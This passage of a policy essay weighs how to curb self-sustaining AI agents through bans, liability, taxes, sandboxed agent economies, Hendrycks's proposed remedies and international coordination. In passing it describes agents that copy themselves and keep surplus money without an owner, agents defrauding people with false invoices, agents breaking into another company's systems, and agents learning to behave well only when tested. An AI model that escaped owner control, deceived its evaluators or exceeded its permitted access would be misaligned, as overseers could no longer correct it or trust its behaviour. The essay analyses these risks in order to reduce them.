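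Rules could not easily separate self-sustaining agents from others by the length of their tasks. Each of Agent A's jobs might take a few hours, but its lineage could continue for years, because the money and notes carry over from one job to the next. A time limit on tasks would also restrict companies more as AI improved, so they would lobby hard to relax it. If the length of task that agents can complete kept doubling every seven months, then after 28 months they could complete tasks 16 times as long as a limit set at today's maximum.

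Whether an agent has "long-term plans of its own" is no easier to test. A pension fund's agent may need to plan forty years ahead on behalf of its members. Agent F's descendants may plan no further than the next job and still multiply because their prices are low. Selection doesn't require foresight, so a rule against long-term planning could ban the pension fund's agent and miss Agent F's descendants.

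A regulator could instead ban any agent that can, without a person's approval, keep its surplus earnings, start copies of itself and continue indefinitely, whatever its purpose. Luna, the AI shop manager, could run a business for years under this rule, because Andon Labs would still own the takings and decide whether to renew or copy it. Agent A would break the rule on the first day, when the engineer gave it the wallet and told it to multiply.

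This rule is clear enough for a host or a court to apply, and it allows nearly everything that customers pay agents to do. Charitable foundations would be a difficult case. If human trustees approved every proposal from an AI manager without reading it, the foundation could keep its earnings, pay for more agents and continue for centuries while complying with the rule. A regulator could require the trustees to sign each decision, but it would be much harder to ensure that they had considered it.

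## Can the incentives of the market be changed?

A ban works only on agents that somebody detects. Changing what is profitable can also affect undetected agents, because it alters the costs and earnings that determine which agents spread. In terms of the Price equation, the aim is to make the covariance between fitness and an unwanted trait negative.

### Making carelessness expensive

Suppose two firms run agents that pay suppliers for their customers. The careful firm has a person approve each batch of payments, which costs $3. The fast firm lets its agents act alone. One unapproved batch in 1,000 goes badly wrong and costs an outsider $5,000, an average of $5 a batch, and approval prevents four-fifths of this damage. The table gives each firm's cost per batch for approval and damages:

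| Share of the damage that firms must pay | Careful firm | Fast firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $0.00 |
| Half | $3.50 | $2.50 |
| Three-quarters | $3.75 | $3.75 |
| All | $4.00 | $5.00 |

If the firms start out equal and each dollar of cost advantage makes a firm's business grow 2% faster a month, then after two years the fast firm will have 80% of the market if there is no liability and 38% if firms pay for all the damage.

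Liability gives a firm reason to prevent damage in the cheapest way, which may not be human review. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. In this example, human approval at that rate would save 68 cents a batch but cost $3, so even a firm that paid for all the damage would replace its reviewers with a better automated checker.

Firms rarely pay for all the damage they do, because some victims never notice it or can't prove who caused it. Hendrycks imagines companies that let their agents risk getting caught breaking the law whenever the fine doesn't exceed the profit. If an offence earns $10,000 and the authorities catch one offender in five, offending is profitable on average whenever the fine is below $50,000.

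Liability is also a poor defence against rare disasters. A firm with $1 million can't pay for $500 million of damage, and a careless firm may outgrow its careful competitors for ten years before anything goes wrong. Compulsory insurance would help, since careless firms would pay higher premiums from the first month. Hosts could also require insurance, which an agent without an owner would have trouble getting.

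Large buyers can change incentives without a new law. A government could buy only agents that hand their work to a replacement within an hour, and test this regularly, which few other customers would do. In the earlier example, more capable agents tend to be less obedient, so obedience rises only if buyers give it more than half the weight they give ability. If ordinary buyers give obedience a weight of 0.3 relative to ability and the government gives it 1.5, the government has to buy just over a sixth of all agents to bring the average above 0.5. But if developers made a special version for the government, the agents they sold to everyone else would be no more obedient than before.

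### Liability law in late 2026

The EU has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must apply the new directive from 9 December 2026. Januschewsky explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that software, including AI, then counts as a product, so a company that sells it can be liable without being at fault, like the maker of a faulty kettle. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament.

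The directive covers only some of the harm agents do. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a firm selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves an agent's losses with the client. The false invoices in Bottleneck Labs' test would therefore probably fall outside the directive. This is a large gap, because cheating people out of money is one of the more realistic ways for an agent to support itself.

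Januschewsky adds that a company can be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates for as long as it controls the software. That gives companies a good reason to maintain their agents, but it might also give a few of them a reason to give up control, which a rule about self-sustaining agents should especially avoid encouraging.

Courts can also apply older law to AI. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling from June that held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users could check the answers. Rulings like this matter because buyers who don't check an agent's work can't select against its mistakes.

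The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament want new liability rules, while the centre-right thinks the EU's AI Act is enough. One Green member wants the rules to cover testing and development as well. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, a podcast hosted by Jahangir (2026), also discusses who should be responsible for harm that occurs before a product goes on sale. This became a practical question when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

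After that break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. A company that thinks its agents are safer than its competitors' might well gain from such a rule.

In the United States, the White House wants lawsuits, and not new rules, to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt whether existing law covers agents that go rogue. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects future conflicts over who pays. Several bills would settle parts of this:

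- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.
- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help outsiders take AI developers to court, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
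- A New Jersey bill would treat chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

The effect of liability depends heavily on whether a victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. The lawyer Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't remove the risk. Competition makes the problem worse if courts judge what is reasonable partly by what other firms do, because once most firms have dropped human approval, dropping it will start to look reasonable. Under strict liability, a company pays for the damage however careful it was, so other firms' practices don't affect whether it is liable.

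### Taxing AI

Current taxes do little to slow the spread of AI agents, and may speed it up. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Five larger technology companies received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. About three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. Suppose a worker costs a firm $100 a day, of which $25 is tax, and an untaxed agent does the same work for $90. The firm saves $10 a day by switching to the agent, although without the tax the worker would have cost only $75.

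Members of Congress have proposed several new taxes, but none is aimed at self-sustaining agents. One bill would put an excise tax on AI tokens to pay for housing, infrastructure and care work (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly wants technology taxes to finance an "AI Horizon Fund" (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take half the stock of the biggest AI firms for a public fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). Other proposals include a tax on data centres' energy (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026).

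| Proposal | What it would tax | Likely effect on which agents spread |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Each token | Favours agents that write less, with or without an owner |
| Kelly's bill | Units of "computational processing" | Favours agents that process less data |
| Energy tax | Electricity used by data centres | Favours smaller and more efficient models |
| Sanders's bill | Half the stock of the biggest AI firms, once | Changes who owns the firms, and little else directly |

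A tax selects for systems that use less of whatever it measures. The tax columnist Leahey (2026) calls it odd that Kelly's bill defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of data. A short question can take far more computing than a long document, so a tax on kilobytes could miss the heaviest users of computing.

A token tax would hit agents with thin margins hardest. If a 20% tax raised Agent A's costs on a $40 job from $30 to $36, its profit would fall from $10 to $4, and it would need 26 jobs instead of 11 before it could make a copy. But an agent with an owner would pay the same tax, so the tax wouldn't put the unowned agent at a disadvantage to it.

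A tax on money an agent holds beyond three months of running costs would be better targeted. An owner could avoid it by withdrawing the money, while an agent without an owner would have to pay. However, taxing one trait can encourage another, as the arithmetic market showed. An agent without an owner could avoid this tax by spending its surplus on copies of itself, so the tax would also have to cover money that agents give to new agents.

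### An economy with a barrier around it

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose changing the market itself. The researchers, all of them at Google DeepMind, use "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. Such an economy can emerge by itself or people can design it, and it can be permeable (open to the human economy) or impermeable (sealed off from it):

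| | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergent** | Agents trade wherever people do, without any overall plan | Agents trade mainly with one another because paying people is awkward |
| **Intentional** | A designed market with supervised links to ordinary money | A test market with play money |

Tomašev and colleagues think we are heading for the top left corner, where agents simply join the existing economy. They worry about crashes that spread too fast for anyone to respond, as in 2010, when automated trading apparently turned a fall in share prices into a sudden collapse. One of their suggestions is to give agents a separate currency and supervise its exchange for ordinary money.

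Suppose agents trade in credits, and the only exchange converts at most $10 million of credits into dollars a day. If a fault makes agents try to sell $1 billion of credits at once, only $10 million is converted on the first day, and regulators have time to close the exchange. The limit also applies when nothing is wrong. A hospital group whose agents have earned $50 million in credits would need at least five days to convert them all to buy new scanners.

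A tighter limit makes the economy safer but less useful, and Tomašev and colleagues write that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". A barrier also protects people less as more of the economy moves behind it. If hospitals bought all their medicines in the agents' market, a crash there would harm patients even if no money crossed the barrier.

No single company or government controls how permeable the barrier around the agent economy is. A firm that let its agents trade directly in dollars would avoid waiting at the exchange and take business from firms that waited. Tomašev and colleagues therefore treat maintaining the barrier as a collective action problem, so relying on the barrier still requires solving one.

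A barrier would also do little about self-sustaining agents if they could buy everything they needed inside it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tying some agent currencies to shared computing power, to distribute it more fairly. But then an agent could earn its running costs without needing dollars. Designers of local currencies for human communities try to prevent hoarding by keeping money moving. Agent credits that expired after 30 days would do the same, so no agent could build up a fortune in them.

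### Auctions, missions and records

The auction proposal comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work on fairness. Each user's agent gets the same number of credits and bids for things like computing power, data or a place at the front of a queue. The result is fair in Dworkin's sense if no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover credits to their own.

Replacing everybody's credits each month, with no option to save them, would also weaken selection for hoarding. Credits would be given out per person rather than according to past profits, so an agent that did well in March would start April with the same budget as every other agent. An agent could still cheat by inventing 1,000 users and collecting their budgets, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human being, for example through an iris scan. They concede that more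 capable agents would still bid better, and that people without agents would need another way to be heard.

In a "mission economy", agents would earn money by contributing to a public goal, such as cutting pollution. The market would then favour agents that helped, or at least agents that scored well on the measure of contribution. Hendrycks tells a story about colonial Delhi, where the government paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. When the government cancelled the bounty, the breeders released their snakes, leaving the city with more cobras than before. If a mission economy closed, it could similarly leave thousands of agents looking for another source of income.

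Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight for these markets. Automated monitors would watch all trades, a second set of AI systems could freeze suspicious accounts, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. Tamper-proof records would help investigators reconstruct what happened. When many agents cause harm together, the researchers would hold the group accountable as a single entity, much as the law treats a corporation. Victims would no longer have to identify the agent at fault, but they would be paid only if the group had money or an owner who could pay.

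Some of this infrastructure could make agents harder to stop. Tomašev and colleagues describe digital identities that an agent might control itself, without a central authority, including a "censorship-resistant" kind for long-lived, valuable agents. Such an identity could help an agent keep trading after its owner or a regulator had tried to stop it. An identity that a person could revoke would be safer.

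Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with small trials, such as running a university's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles. Simulations could come before these trials. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes virtual economies in which people can change the rules and watch how agents adapt. If a tax on hoarding might cause a burst of copying, for example, people could find that out in a simulation without anyone losing real money.

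### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks thinks people can still escape the evolutionary process he describes. He starts with agents' motivations. A developer could train an agent to consult a simulated "moral parliament", in which each ethical theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be right. The delegates bargain and vote, so no single theory decides everything. This approach has a weakness, because training rewards agents for passing tests. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that cut emissions only during official tests, and Hendrycks expects that agents could similarly learn to behave well only when tested.

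Hendrycks therefore also proposes internal constraints. One is an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks immoral actions before the agent takes them. Others are tools for inspecting an agent's workings and checks on whether it reports its beliefs honestly. But an agent that had deceived itself could pass an honesty check. Hendrycks notes that 94% of academics in one survey rated themselves in the top half of their field, and they presumably believed what they said.

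Competition threatens all these measures, because an agent with a conscience would pass up some profitable actions. Liability and inspections could make those actions unprofitable, so such motivations and constraints are most likely to last where institutions make them worth having.

The institution Hendrycks discusses most is an "AI Leviathan", a group of agents that band together, with human help, against any agent that tries to dominate. He compares it to the way people have united against would-be tyrants. The group would fail if one agent became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if the group turned against people.

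To prevent this, Hendrycks suggests making the spread of AI depend on humans. Reef corals have a similar arrangement with the algae they shelter, taking up to 90% of the organic material the algae produce. But Hendrycks expects agents to eventually evolve ways around any such dependence, because they would be more efficient without it.

Since every measure is imperfect, Hendrycks wants to use many at once. If four independent safeguards each miss 20% of dangerous agents, only 0.16% get past all four. The calculation is wrong if the safeguards share a weakness. If agents that behave well whenever somebody is watching can fool all four, up to 20% could get through.

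Hendrycks also wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, but before accidents happen rather than after. Finally, he calls for companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to remove the competitive pressure itself.

### Countries that hold back

A country that restrains its agents could fall behind one that doesn't. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and restraint cuts one country's growth by a third. If the restrained economy grows at 4% a year and the other at 6%, the other will be 46% larger after 20 years. If AI raises those rates to 20% and 30%, it will be about five times as large. Restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as agents become more powerful.

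Not every rule costs this much. A country can apply its liability law to every agent sold there, including foreign ones, so that its own firms are at a disadvantage only abroad. A rule that saves more money by preventing fraud than it costs would make the country richer.

Competition between countries has probably already affected liability law. Stanciuc reports that the European Commission withdrew its AI liability proposal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. Fear of falling behind can weaken a rule whether or not the fear is justified, so the withdrawal doesn't prove that the proposal would have harmed Europe's economy.

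### When could people stop the competition?

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future needn't be bad. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were less well fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, though no one had decided that humanity should farm.

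Assadi names three conditions that could prevent such a future:

- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants.
- Countries could coordinate closely enough to do this without a world government.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could safely ignore its competitors.

If nothing else can prevent an evolutionary future, its probability is at least:

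**P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)**

Assadi gives no estimate of his own. But if each condition were 60% likely to hold, given that any earlier ones had failed, the chance of an evolutionary future would be at least 6.4%, leaving aside the possibility that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first.

The formula may overstate the risk, because uncompetitive practices can survive without any of the three conditions. Assadi's example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and more of it could make them more competitive. He thinks such practices may survive only temporarily. Technology now changes so quickly that selection rarely has time to eliminate them, but if progress slowed, those that cause a small disadvantage each year might gradually disappear.

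None of the three conditions seems to hold for AI at the end of 2026. There is no world government, and even the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tries to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, mostly relies on withholding help from countries that break the rules. A strong defensive advantage also looks unlikely when agents can break into a company's systems over the internet. A country that banned unowned agents could still suffer attacks from agents running elsewhere.

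Coordination has gone furthest inside the EU. The new product liability rules apply to all member states, so none of them can legally attract AI companies by exempting software from liability. But the EU can't stop the United States from attracting those companies with weaker rules. When the European Parliament debated a global framework for AI in October 2026, MEPs spent much of the time arguing over the EU's own abandoned liability rules.

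Assadi's other examples are more encouraging. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and moved along one spot each day. They could see when a boat was in the wrong place, so they watched one another and needed no outside authority. Countries also limited CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But AI agents would be harder to monitor than fishing boats, because a government can't easily see what agents are doing in another country's data centres.

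Countries could make their promises to each other more credible by depositing money in advance. Researchers have proposed that the signatories of environmental treaties deposit large sums, which they would lose if they broke the agreement. If a country could gain $20 billion by secretly dropping its limits on agents, with a 50% chance of getting caught, the deposit would have to exceed $40 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average.

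This depends on inspections that both sides trust. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to hide a way to cheat in software for checking nuclear warheads. The winning program could be made to accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead. A government could hide a similar trick in software meant to count AI agents.

AI might make coordination easier, by helping leaders negotiate or by enforcing rules that don't change when governments do. Assadi is cautious about this, since future AI may be no easier to read or alter than a human brain. He is also wary of a world government, which could become a tyranny with no outside competitor to weaken it, and thinks agreements between countries may be more promising. He admits that if competition shapes history more than decisions do, efforts to stop it may also fail. But governments today can negotiate with the rest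 of the world, which Stone Age farmers could not do.
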